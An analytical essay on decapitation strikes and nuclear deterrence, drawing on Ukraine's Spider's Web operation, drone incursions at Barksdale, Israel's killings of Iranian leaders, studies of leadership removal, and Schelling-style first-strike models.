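Ukraine's strikes do not appear to have come close to threatening Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, air-launched weapons account for 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, or 21 percent, and most of the others sit on land-based missiles and in submarines. About 65 bombers have a strategic nuclear role. If all eight Tu-95s in OSW's count were among them, Russia lost 12 percent of the bombers that deliver 21 percent of its strategic warheads, or about 2.5 percent of its strategic nuclear force. Using Ukraine's claim of 34 percent instead of 12 raises the loss to 7 percent. Destroying a bomber also does not destroy its warheads, which another aircraft might carry.

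Gottemoeller concedes that deterrence between Russia and the United States still holds, because neither could destroy enough of the other's weapons to prevent retaliation, and she notes that Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory. The disagreement is therefore largely about what Russia's nuclear threat was meant to prevent. Russia's arsenal failed if it was supposed to protect every bomber and radar, but Spider's Web did not test whether it could prevent an attack that would disarm or destroy the state.

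The second purpose is much more important, but Gottemoeller's point about empty threats still holds. Russia published a condition for using nuclear weapons, Ukraine arguably met it, and Russia did not use them. The next country that considers such an attack will notice this, but it cannot know how many bombers or radars it could destroy before Russia decided to act on the condition.

We can learn little from any of this about an attack on the leadership. Such an attack could leave the whole nuclear force unusable unless the launch order could get out some other way, as the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to ensure. Russia also used no nuclear weapons after alleging in 2023 and again in 2025 that Ukrainian drones had attacked Putin's residences, but he was unhurt, and the Kremlin may not have believed its own claim about the 2025 attack, at Valdai.

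### Drones over an American bomber base

The United States keeps its bombers in the open too. On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana ordered everyone there to take shelter after someone reported a drone overhead. Barksdale is home to B-52 bombers and to the headquarters that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. The order lasted a few hours, but drones kept flying over the base for days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern* (2026) calls them the first publicly reported drone incursions over an American bomber base.

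The number of drones remains in dispute. A confidential briefing document of 15 March described "multiple waves of 12-15 drones" over the flight line and other sensitive areas (Margolin and Katersky, 2026, *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted*). They flew for about four hours a day and appeared to be custom-built and hard to jam. The analysts suspected that the operators were testing how the base would react. But DroneXL (2026) reported that Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, after an official briefing on 27 March, spoke of five unauthorised flights, one by a hobbyist and four of unclear origin. Air Force Global Strike Command's *FACT CHECK*, published to correct "inaccurate and incomplete reporting", mentions several incursions that varied in length and in the number of drones, but gives no total.

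The two counts can be partly reconciled if Cassidy was counting incursions, not aircraft. The briefing document covers seven days and reports no drones detected on two of them, which leaves five days with flights. This explanation is a guess, however, and it does not account for how a lone hobbyist could be responsible for one of the five if each was a wave of a dozen drones. The first count may also have been too high, since people on the ground easily misjudge lights in the sky and the briefing was written soon after the flights. Cassidy said that investigators had recovered a drone but were not sure it was one of those that had flown over the base.

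The official accounts also differ on how much harm the flights did. The command says operations continued "unabated", but according to the briefing document, drones over the base force it to shut the flight line. Nobody was hurt, and no drone is known to have carried a weapon. By late August the authorities had not announced any arrests or named an operator.

The Barksdale flights are therefore weak evidence that an enemy was rehearsing an attack, but better evidence of how well bases can defend against drones. Drones flew over a nuclear bomber base on several days, and the Air Force could not say afterwards who had sent them. The base would not say whether it had tried to bring any down. That same month the head of Northern Command told Congress that his forces defeat about a quarter of the drones they detect over bases, up from almost none a year earlier.

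### What Strategic Command has concluded

US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear force of about 400 land-based missiles, 140 bombers and 14 missile submarines, has taken Spider's Web seriously. An unnamed official said in the Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (24 August 2026) that the command's leaders had discussed the attack and still did. According to DroneXL's account of the interview, the same official said the command was looking for ways to protect its nuclear communications and command links, and named drones as one of the threats. A second official said the command was examining the problem "from both a policy and capability lens" and wanted defenders to have the authority they need.

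Neither official named a weapon, a budget or a law that the command wanted. DroneXL takes this to mean there is still no working answer, nearly 15 months after the attack. That may be too harsh, since officials have good reason not to tell a reporter how nuclear bases are defended. Global Strike Command said in March that it had sent extra equipment to some sites, but it withheld the details for that reason.

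Satellites can photograph some kinds of protection, such as aircraft shelters. A roof over a parked aircraft hides it and stops a small explosive charge. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article cites a count by the Hudson Institute, an American research centre, which found that China had built more than 400 aircraft shelters within a decade, while the United States added 22 in the Indo-Pacific over the same period.

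## Does killing its leaders stop a state from fighting?

Iran provides the best recent evidence on whether armed forces fight on without their leaders. Israel killed much of Iran's high command in June 2025, then killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the replacement commanders on 28 February 2026. Iran fired back both times, and it was still at war with the United States in mid-November 2026.

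### Operation Rising Lion

Israel's first attack, Operation Rising Lion, began just after midnight on 13 June 2025. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes two stages. Israeli commandos had reportedly placed small explosive drones inside Iran months earlier. In the first stage, these drones hit air defence radars and communications sites and drew attention to the western approaches to Tehran. In the second, which began minutes later, more than 200 fighter aircraft struck over 100 nuclear and military targets. The dead included Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of staff of the armed forces, and Hossein Salami, who led the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic and controls most of its missiles.

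It is hard to say how much the drones mattered. CSIS credits them with overloading Iran's warning network, but it published this while the operation was still under way. Israeli aircraft had already destroyed much of Iran's long-range air defence in October 2024, so the fighters might have got through without the drones, perhaps with some losses.

The shock disrupted Iran's command only briefly. Iran first replied with about 100 drones, compared with more than 200 drones and missiles in a single attack in April 2024. But by the night of 13 June it was firing ballistic missiles at Israel. Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, count twelve waves of attacks in all, with between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 drones. The last wave came minutes before the fighting ended on 24 June.

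The later waves were less coordinated and less effective than the early ones. Carvalho and Rego think the deaths of so many generals contributed to this, along with the loss of launchers, radars and depots. Israel was killing commanders and destroying equipment at the same time, so nobody can fully separate the effects. A force that has lost many launchers will fire smaller salvoes whoever commands it, but poor timing between units is easier to attribute to the loss of commanders.

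### How Israel found and killed Khamenei

According to Giustozzi (2026), in *Managing chaos*, Khamenei still lived mostly in bunkers after the June war and changed them often. But he wanted to hold proper meetings of his top security councils now and then, and he did not want to subject senior colleagues to the indignity of walking through the tunnels. He therefore held the meeting on the morning of 28 February above ground, at his residence.

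The CIA had been tracking Khamenei for months and learned of the meeting in advance. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, says the agency had improved its methods by watching how Iran's leaders moved and communicated under attack the previous June. The CIA passed his position to Israel. The United States and Israel had planned to open the war at night but moved the attack to the morning to strike during the meeting.

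Israeli jets took off at about 6 a.m. Israeli time. Their long-range missiles hit the compound just over two hours later, at about 9.40 a.m. in Tehran. Khamenei was in one building and senior security officials in another nearby. The day's strikes also killed the defence minister, the chief of staff and Mohammad Pakpour, who had led the Guards since Salami's death.

The US government was vague about its role. CBS News' *CIA intelligence led to strike that killed Khamenei in Iran, source says* (2026) reports that Republican congressman Mike Turner said Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told him the United States did not target Khamenei or the leadership. The missiles were Israeli, so that may be true of the strike itself, but it is an odd description of an operation that depended on the CIA's information.

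Published accounts show who did what, but none gives each weapon's share of the work. A percentage would mean little, because each part depended on the others.

| | Opening of Rising Lion, June 2025 | Strike on Khamenei, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Agents placed drones in Iran months ahead, and Israel knew where to find commanders | Months of tracking, then advance word of one meeting |
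| Drones | Hit radars and communications, and distracted the defenders | None mentioned |
| Crewed aircraft | More than 200 | Relatively few |
| Missiles and bombs | Struck over 100 targets | Long-range missiles, launched from the jets, destroyed the compound |

Drones helped open the first campaign but apparently had no part in the later killing of Khamenei. Intelligence was essential both times, but not always enough. Khamenei survived the June 2025 war at least partly because of a political decision. Trump said that month that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding, and American officials said Trump had vetoed an Israeli plan to kill him.

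### Iran's mosaic defence

Iran had been preparing for the loss of its leaders for about twenty years. In 2003 its planners watched American forces defeat Iraq's centralised army within weeks. In 2005 the Revolutionary Guards announced a doctrine called mosaic defence, developed by General Mohammad Ali Jafari, who became their commander two years later. It divided the Guards into 31 commands, matching Iran's provinces. Each has its own headquarters, intelligence and weapons, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia.

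Iran's provincial commands answer to Tehran in peacetime, but if they lose contact, they follow instructions they already hold. This is pre-delegation applied to conventional weapons. "Every province is a mosaic," the defence specialist Farzin Nadimi says in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, adding that its commanders have the power to make decisions.

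Jafari designed the 31 provincial commands to wear down an invading army with ambushes and local resistance, but no army invaded. The commands also cannot fully explain why Iran kept firing missiles across the Middle East, because most of those missiles belong to the Guards' Aerospace Force. Two other measures probably mattered more. Commanders had named successors up to three levels down, according to Reuters' sources in L'Orient-Le Jour's *Revolutionary Guard takes wartime lead, adopts stricter stance*. Giustozzi reports that each branch of the Guards, including the Aerospace Force and the navy, also began to run itself. Small teams left their offices and kept changing where they met. His sources inside the Guards told him that Pakpour's death had made little difference to their work.

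Iran's command system worked less well in June 2025 than in 2026. Carvalho and Rego's explanation is that the first attack surprised Iran, while the American build-up before the second gave it time to prepare. That is plausible, but the wars also differed in ways unrelated to command. In 2025 Iran aimed almost entirely at Israel, while in 2026 it also attacked the Gulf states, which its many shorter-range missiles can reach. Iran would therefore have looked more resilient in the second war even if its command system had not improved.

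### Fighting on with less control

Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi described the system in operation on 1 March, the day after the strike. He told Al Jazeera that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He was partly explaining why Iranian weapons had struck Oman, a friendly neighbour that had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. Araghchi blamed a mistake by units that the leadership could not reach directly, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026).

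On the same day, Araghchi boasted on social media that bombing Tehran had "no impact on our ability to conduct war". The two statements can both be true. Units that do not need Tehran's permission to fire can keep fighting after its leaders are killed, but their independence also means Tehran cannot stop them from firing at the wrong country.

Iran kept firing missiles and drones for weeks, hitting or threatening Israel, American bases and Gulf energy sites, although the pace fell. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that dispersed units are harder to find and destroy but also do less damage, because they cannot mass their fire. Dispersal could explain the slower pace, but so could Iran losing launchers or saving missiles for a long war.

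The evidence for weak control over targets is more mixed. Reuters' sources said mid-level officers had authority to strike neighbouring states. Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks in unusually direct terms, and neither would have served Iran, which did not need more enemies.

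But Araghchi had a reason to blame units out of contact: he could placate Oman without admitting that anyone in Tehran had ordered the strike. Giustozzi also argues that the wider attacks on the Gulf were deliberate. According to his sources, the Guards had planned a massive missile attack on Israel alone. They began with a limited response, apparently hoping that Trump would stop. After Khamenei's death was confirmed, they chose to create a regional crisis, hoping that high oil and gas prices would make the war unbearable for their enemies. However, these sources belong to the Guards and had their own reason to appear in charge.

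Both accounts may be partly right. The leadership could have decided to attack the Gulf and left local officers to pick many of the targets. In that case, the campaign would have been intentional even though some of its worst mistakes were accidental.

The April ceasefire is better evidence of whether Iran's leaders controlled their forces than anything Iranian officials said. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce on 8 April, and state television read out a statement in the new supreme leader's name telling the forces to stop firing for the time being. Both sides broke the truce many times, but the large barrages stopped and Trump extended it. Iran's leaders must have had enough control by then to halt most of their forces, whether or not they had lost it earlier.

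A state that keeps fighting after its leaders are killed may not control every weapon it has. In mid-June, the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end their war. A week later, an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz. It killed nobody and did little damage, but it set off strikes and counterstrikes that destroyed the agreement within weeks, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026). If a local commander used pre-delegated authority to launch the drone without orders, then pre-delegation allowed one cheap drone to undo months of diplomacy. But nobody has shown that this happened, and Iran's leaders had their own motive for a show of force, since they wanted control of the strait.

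General instructions are also risky because commanders write them for the situation they foresee, and a unit cut off from headquarters may not learn that the situation has changed. It might keep attacking a country that has just offered to mediate, or keep fighting because it has not heard of a truce. Nuclear powers face the same problem, with far higher stakes, if they pre-delegate authority to launch.

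### Who took over, and who could make peace

The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* noted that it was unclear who was running Iran on the evening of the strike. Under the constitution, the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric formed an interim council the next day. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba to the post, which had been vacant for eight days.

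Mojtaba Khamenei had never held a government position, and he has not led in any visible way. By early June he had issued about a dozen written messages repeating his father's confrontational line but had not appeared in public, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. In July he stayed away from the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and sent no message (Hafezi and McDowall 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Israeli officials say the strike that killed his father also badly wounded him (Perry 2026, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*). These officials have an interest in making him look weak, but his long absence makes their claim easier to believe.

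Power passed mainly to the Revolutionary Guards. Six Iranian and regional sources told Reuters in the first days of the war that the Guards now took part in every major decision, and that their new commander, Ahmad Vahidi, attended every high-level meeting. He was their third commander in under nine months. By July, a group of soldiers, clerics and civilians, rather than one man, was making decisions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026).

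Trump and Netanyahu had both called on Iranians to take over their government once the bombing had weakened it. Giustozzi writes that the attack's first achievement was instead to complete Iran's shift towards military rule. The Guards were more hostile to the Gulf monarchies than Khamenei had been, and they distrusted anyone who wanted to negotiate with Washington.

The killings probably made the war harder to end. A painful settlement needs someone with the authority to impose it on people who would rather keep fighting. Iran's first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, had that authority. In 1988 he accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, which he compared to drinking poison, and the Guards obeyed him. An unseen successor probably could not do the same. The survivors also had reason to suspect one another, because someone had told the enemy about Khamenei's meeting. Some wondered whether colleagues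 were plotting to keep the regime in place under leaders acceptable to Washington.

Israel then killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, on 17 March. Larijani was one of only two politicians the Guards fully trusted, according to Giustozzi's sources. He had been arguing that Iran was too weak to negotiate, so his death removed an opponent of immediate talks. It also removed one of the few civilians who might later have persuaded the Guards to accept a deal.

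Iran's new leaders could still reach agreements, as they did in April and June. Trump called them "smart" and "very rational" in June, when he was trying to close a deal with them. They found it harder to maintain an agreement or to offer more. After American strikes on Iran on 8 July, Trump declared the ceasefire over, though he said talks would continue (Holland and Alashray 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). On 28 July the Guards fired several ballistic missiles at an air base in Jordan that American forces use. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 29, 2026* judged that the regime had probably intended a surprise attack to wear down American resolve. Iran could evidently still plan a surprise attack five months after Khamenei's death.

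By August the leadership was openly divided. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026*, officials who managed the economy warned that its decline could threaten the regime, while other top officials refused any concessions.

Divided leadership is only one explanation for the long war, and perhaps not the main one. By mid-November Trump was relying on a naval blockade to force concessions on Iran's nuclear programme, while Tehran thought his party's election losses had improved its bargaining position. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, said that each side defines the end of the war in terms the other cannot accept (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*). Ali Khamenei had resisted American demands for decades and might have been just as stubborn, though nobody can know what he would have signed.

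### What the statistical studies found

One country's experience cannot settle the question, so researchers have tried to answer it by studying many cases. Most researchers studied militant groups, which lose leaders far more often than states do.

The best-known pessimistic result is from a 2009 article by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, who examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a militant group lost a senior figure to killing or capture. She counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, which happened 17 percent of the time, as Schneier notes in *The Effectiveness of Political Assassinations*. Groups that lost leaders were also less likely to decline than groups that did not. For religious groups, the chance of collapse was 17 percent after such a loss and 33 percent without one. Large and old groups were especially resilient.

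In these figures, religious groups were more likely to survive when their leaders were killed, but the killings may not have caused this, because governments do not pick their targets at random. They probably put most effort into the strongest groups, which would have been likely to survive anyway, and that would make the policy look worse than it is. Targeting can also make the policy look better than it is, because a group that is already falling apart has more informers, so its leaders are easier to find.

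Two articles published in 2012 reached more favourable conclusions. Bryan Price studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those that lost a leader were significantly more likely to end. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not, but the effect halved within ten years and had almost disappeared after twenty.

Price's result conflicts with Jordan's less than it seems to. If a young group had a 3 percent chance of ending in a given year (an invented figure), multiplying that by eight would give 24 percent, and the group would still survive the year about three times out of four. Killing a leader can therefore make a group much more likely to end and still usually fail to end it. The studies also measure different outcomes, since Jordan looked for collapse soon after the loss, whereas Price counted a group's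 end even if it came many years later.

Patrick Johnston dealt with the selection problem more directly. He studied 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, drawn from 90 campaigns, and compared the successes with the failures. Governments try hardest against particular kinds of leaders, but once an attempt is under way, its outcome depends heavily on luck, such as whether the leader left the house ten minutes earlier. The failed attempts therefore show roughly what would have happened after the successful ones if the leader had escaped. Johnston found that successful attempts made campaigns more likely to end soon and in the government's favour, and reduced insurgent violence.

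The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had used the same idea to study national leaders. They collected 298 assassination attempts since 1875. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move from autocracy to democracy after a successful attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. The results for war were less clear. Small conflicts tended to get worse after a leader was killed, and there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner.

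### How far the findings apply to states

Jordan, Price and Johnston studied organisations without a state's resources. A militant group may depend on its founder for money, contacts and secrets. A state has a treasury and rules of succession, and its army routinely promotes replacements. This suggests that states should withstand the loss of leaders better than most militant groups. The Islamic Republic is also large, religious and 47 years old, so Jordan and Price would both predict resilience if it were a militant group. This is only an analogy, since neither study included governments.

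The studies also measure success by whether militant groups collapse (Jordan) or how long they survive (Price), and neither measure would show a brief military advantage. A state can lose a war without collapsing, as Japan did in 1945, and an attacker may only need the enemy's army to fight badly for a week. Rising Lion did quite well by that standard, since the confusion in Iran's command helped Israel through the dangerous first hours.

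Jones and Olken's work is the most relevant because it deals with national leaders, but it does not fit Iran closely either. Most of the assassins in their data were individuals or small groups, and they usually killed one leader in an otherwise intact country. The opening strikes of the 2026 war killed more than 40 Iranian officials, and the bombing continued for over five weeks. An outside attack may also be more likely than a killing by a fellow citizen to rally people to a government they dislike. So far Iran has moved towards military rule, not democracy. But a single case does not contradict a 13-point average effect towards democracy, and less than a year has passed.

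A leader's death can end a war. Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay ended in 1870 when Brazilian troops killed its president, Francisco Solano López, who had refused to surrender. Angola's civil war ended within weeks of the death of the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi in 2002. Both men had personally kept their wars going when their forces were close to defeat. Khamenei's case was different. Israel's military estimated that Iran still had about 2,500 missiles when the war began, and the Guards had their own reasons to keep fighting without him.

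## Does cheaper decapitation make striking first more tempting?

Iran kept fighting after its leaders died, so a government planning a decapitation strike should not count on escaping retaliation. It may still strike first if it thinks waiting would be worse.

### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two sides to war when both prefer peace. He gave the example of an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Each man's fear gives the other a further reason to fire. In the book that later included the paper, Schelling (1980) imagines the survivor of a Wild West gunfight explaining that the other man "was about to kill me in self-defense".

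Schelling tested the idea with a game. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it alone attacks, −0.5 if only the other side attacks, and 0 if both do. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps by accident or out of irrationality. If that chance is the same for both, they hold back when it is below 50 percent and attack when it is above. At 20 percent, for example, each side can expect to score 0.64 by holding back and 0.4 by attacking. At 80 percent, the expected scores are 0.04 and 0.1 respectively.

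Fear adds nothing to the existing risk until one side exceeds that limit. War is then certain, because the other side will attack first to forestall an attack, and both sides know this. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019), the result disappointed Schelling, who had hoped to show fear building up gradually and then devised a second model based on false alarms.

How likely an enemy attack must be before striking first makes sense depends on what a side gains by surprise. In a footnote, Schelling assumed that a surprise attack succeeds only some of the time. If a successful surprise is worth 0.8 and works a quarter of the time, striking first makes sense only when the other side is more than 80 percent likely to attack. If it works three quarters of the time, the threshold falls to 40 percent. A new weapon could therefore make striking first much more tempting for two governments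 that already fear each other without changing anything between two calm ones.

### A first strike in numbers

The same reasoning applies to an attack on leaders. Every number in the following model is invented. One side is deciding whether to try to kill the other side's leaders before a possible enemy attack. Retaliation would do it 100 units of harm, and so would an enemy first strike. The enemy is certain to retaliate if the attempt fails and 20 percent likely to retaliate if it succeeds.

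With a 20 percent chance of success, the expected loss from striking is (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 20) = 84. The expected loss from waiting is 100 times the chance that the enemy attacks. Striking first therefore pays only if an enemy attack is more than 84 percent likely. With a 60 percent chance of success, the expected loss falls to (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 20) = 52, so a slightly better than even chance of an enemy attack is enough. In general:

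threshold = 1 − *s* × (1 − *r*)

Here *s* is the chance that decapitation succeeds and *r* is the chance of retaliation if it does.

| Chance that decapitation succeeds | Threshold if retaliation is 20% likely without the leader | Threshold if it is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 52% | 94% |
| 100% | 20% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the target has arranged for its forces to retaliate without their leader. Even an attacker with a 60 percent chance of success would have to be 94 percent sure that an attack was coming.

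The formula leaves out the price of the weapon because the difference between a $400 drone and a $4 million missile is trivial compared with the cost of a war. Cheap drones make a first strike more tempting only if they raise the chance of success or lower the chance of retaliation. In the earlier invented example of an attempt on a leader, better autonomy raised the chance of success from 4 to 9 percent. That would lower the threshold from 97 to 93 percent, which would still leave a first strike hardly tempting. Better autonomy and better intelligence together raised the chance of success to 25 percent, which would lower the threshold to 80 percent.

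Reciprocal fear matters when each side can kill the other's leaders. Suppose each has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, and one comes to believe the other is 55 percent likely to attack. That side should now strike. The other can work this out, so it should strike too, even if it had seen little risk of attack until then. If only one side can reach the other's leaders, the weaker side gains nothing in this model by striking first, however frightened it is.

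### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that the harm from retaliation is always 100. A first strike usually hits weapons as well as leaders. If it destroyed enough weapons to halve that harm, the thresholds of 84 and 52 percent would fall to 42 and 26 percent.

The model also includes only two choices, whereas a real government can negotiate, move its leaders or put its forces on alert. It leaves out what an attacker hopes to gain and the allies the attacker might lose by starting a war. Nobody in a crisis can estimate the chance of an enemy attack precisely enough to tell 52 percent from 70 percent.

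Governments have rarely gone to war just to get in first. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars, in which a side attacks because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent, among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, 29 percent of 79 major wars since Napoleon's time, but it includes preventive wars, which a state starts because it fears its enemy will be stronger later. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that pre-emptive wars are rare because the advantage of going first seldom outweighs the losses from fighting. A small advantage still reduces the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, so it may contribute to wars that begin for other reasons.

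### A chance that will not last

The strike on Khamenei was closer to prevention than to pre-emption. Trump justified the attack on Iran partly by the danger of Iranian missiles reaching the United States, but Fortune (2026) notes that American military intelligence had said Iran could build a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to. That threat did not require an immediate attack.

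Khamenei's meeting with his inner circle made striking first more tempting. *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle* (Landay, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites American sources who said that confirmation of the meeting set the operation in motion. An American official said the attack had to hit Khamenei first to preserve surprise, which suggests a fear that he would otherwise go into hiding. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* calls the information about the meeting decisive in the decision to strike immediately, while Fortune's source said only that it was part of the reason for the timing. Neither account shows that the war depended on this information. The attackers had already planned their opening strikes, so the meeting explains the war's timing more clearly than its cause.

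In a crisis that could still go either way, such an opportunity might affect whether a government strikes at all. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of killing the enemy's leader today, but only 20 percent tomorrow, once the leader has gone underground. Under the model, it should strike first only if it thinks the likelihood of an enemy attack is above 52 percent today, or above 84 percent tomorrow. If it thinks an attack is 60 percent likely, it should strike today but hold back tomorrow.

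A leader who fears a strike can hide early. But governments also send their leaders to bunkers when they are about to start a war, so hiding could convince the other side that an attack is coming. Hiding regularly causes less alarm than disappearing in the middle of a crisis.

### What drones add to a crisis

Cheap drones increase the number of actors who could attack a leader. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that war zones spread practical skills that manuals can't teach, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions. It reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reached 260 in the first half of 2023. These figures show how quickly a group without an air force can adopt drones, though they are not about attacks on national leaders.

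The first-strike model fits such groups poorly, since few of them expect a foreign army to attack. The greater danger is that they could cause a crisis between others. Schelling noted that a third party could provoke a war between two suspicious states through an act "of ambiguous authorship", and a cartel or militia could do this unintentionally.

Launching drones from inside the target's country deprives the target of warning. In its analysis of Rising Lion, CSIS argues that hidden drones combined with long-range strikes cut the time to manage a crisis from hours or days to minutes. It also thinks that low costs let states gamble, since they lose little if an attack fails. But a state loses much more if the people who hide the drones are caught. According to JINSA's *Special Operations by Israel and Ukraine Were Immediate Tactical Successes*, Rising Lion took years to prepare and involved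 hundreds of Mossad agents, and Iran said it had arrested several agents before the attack.

No government could improvise an operation like that during a crisis, so the drones would have to be there already. That would make it harder for a state to reassure its enemy. Schelling admired President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection because a state that is not planning a surprise attack gains by letting its enemy see that it isn't. Aerial photographs can show that bombers are sitting on their runways, but they cannot rule out drones hidden in a warehouse in the enemy's capital. If police found such drones during a crisis, their government might well take them as a sign of an imminent attack, even if they had been there for years.

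### When nobody knows who did it

Doubt about attribution lowers the expected loss from an attack in a way that a lower drone price does not. If the attacker in the model thinks the enemy has only a 50 percent chance of ever identifying it, its expected loss at a 20 percent chance of success falls from 84 to 42. Tripling the chance of success to 60 percent lowered the loss only to 52.

However, a state that strikes first out of fear gains little from anonymity. It would be the obvious suspect, and if it followed up with its main attack, that would confirm its responsibility. Anonymity helps an attacker more in quiet times, or when two other states are already quarrelling.

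*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this second situation. Several possible attackers face one defender, who sees only an unreliable signal of who was responsible and wants to punish only the guilty. The paper was written with cyberattacks in mind, but the problem is much the same for a drone found in pieces after a strike. The main result, put simply in an earlier draft, is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, they all do. The aggressive one attracts suspicion, which gives the others cover.

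Suppose a foreign state, B, kills a president in a drone attack, and investigators suspect either B or another foreign state, A. Based on the two states' past behaviour, they initially put the probability of guilt at 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. They then find wreckage that is twice as likely if B did it as if A did. The odds are now 0.7 × 1 for A against 0.3 × 2 for B, so A is still the main suspect, at 54 percent, even though the wreckage points towards B.

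Better investigation does not always solve this problem. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence can weaken if the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute, or insists on too much certainty before responding. Committing to a retaliation policy in advance helps, but a policy of retaliating harder after every signal does not. A leader whose predecessor has just been killed may find it hard to wait for forensic results. After drones exploded over the Kremlin in 2023, a cautious American assessment of who was responsible took three weeks to reach the press.

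### Mistaking a small attack for a large one

Leaders may also know who attacked them but misjudge what the attack means. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling writes that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given system, reducing one usually makes the other more likely. With drones, the harder distinction is between an isolated attack and the start of a war.

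Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government thinks a full-scale attack is 10 percent likely and that such an attack would begin with drones 80 percent of the time. If no full-scale attack is coming, there is still a 5 percent chance that someone sends drones at the capital. If drones then arrive, the chance that a full-scale attack has begun rises from 10 to 64 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.125). That is above the first-strike model's 52 percent threshold but below its 84 percent threshold.

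If drones become so common that the chance of an isolated attack is 30 percent instead of 5, the same event raises the government's estimate only to 23 percent. The spread of cheap drones could therefore make any one attack less alarming. Spider's Web and Rising Lion have the opposite effect, because they showed military planners that small drones can be the first stage of a much larger attack.

Russia has so far avoided the most dangerous version of this mistake, since it did not treat Spider's Web as the start of an attempt to disarm it. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for over three years, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Two nuclear powers not yet at war would have more to fear from an unexplained explosion at a command post. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as AI-steered drones become faster and more numerous, every nuclear power will have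 to assume a greater risk of losing its forces or its command system. Today's cheap drones pose little such danger to large nuclear forces with ample backups, but a government might act just as readily on an exaggerated fear.

On the Korean peninsula, even a limited attack by a known enemy could escalate. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and it openly threatens to kill the North's leaders. Its strategy is to intercept incoming missiles, strike the North's missiles first if an attack looks imminent, and retaliate by killing the leadership with missiles or special forces. In *South Korea’s Offensive Military Strategy and Its Dilemma* (CSIS, early 2024), Sungmin Cho imagines a repeat of November 2010, when North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. The South would now strike the command post responsible. Kim Jong-un, who has heard South Korean ministers talk about killing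 him, might fear that he was next and use nuclear weapons first. South Korea would then see signs of a nuclear launch and begin its pre-emptive strikes.

In *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), Bowers and Hiim explain why such a mistake would be hard to correct. A government that has threatened to kill enemy leaders cannot easily persuade them that a particular strike has a more limited aim. The leaders may be afraid to call and ask, since a call could reveal where they are. They also have very little time, because a ballistic missile covers 500 km in about six minutes. In the Korean case, the threat comes mainly from missiles and special forces, but cheap drones could add to the confusion if neither Korea knew who had launched them.

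### Does personal danger make leaders careful?

South Korea hopes the threat will restrain Kim by making him fear for his own life. According to a defence of the strategy in War on the Rocks, the message to North Korea is that everyone who takes part in a decision to use nuclear weapons will be removed, including Kim. Cho adds that the threat is conditional: Kim will die if he uses nuclear weapons, but not otherwise. A dictator might accept the loss of many of his soldiers, so threatening him personally could work where other threats fail.

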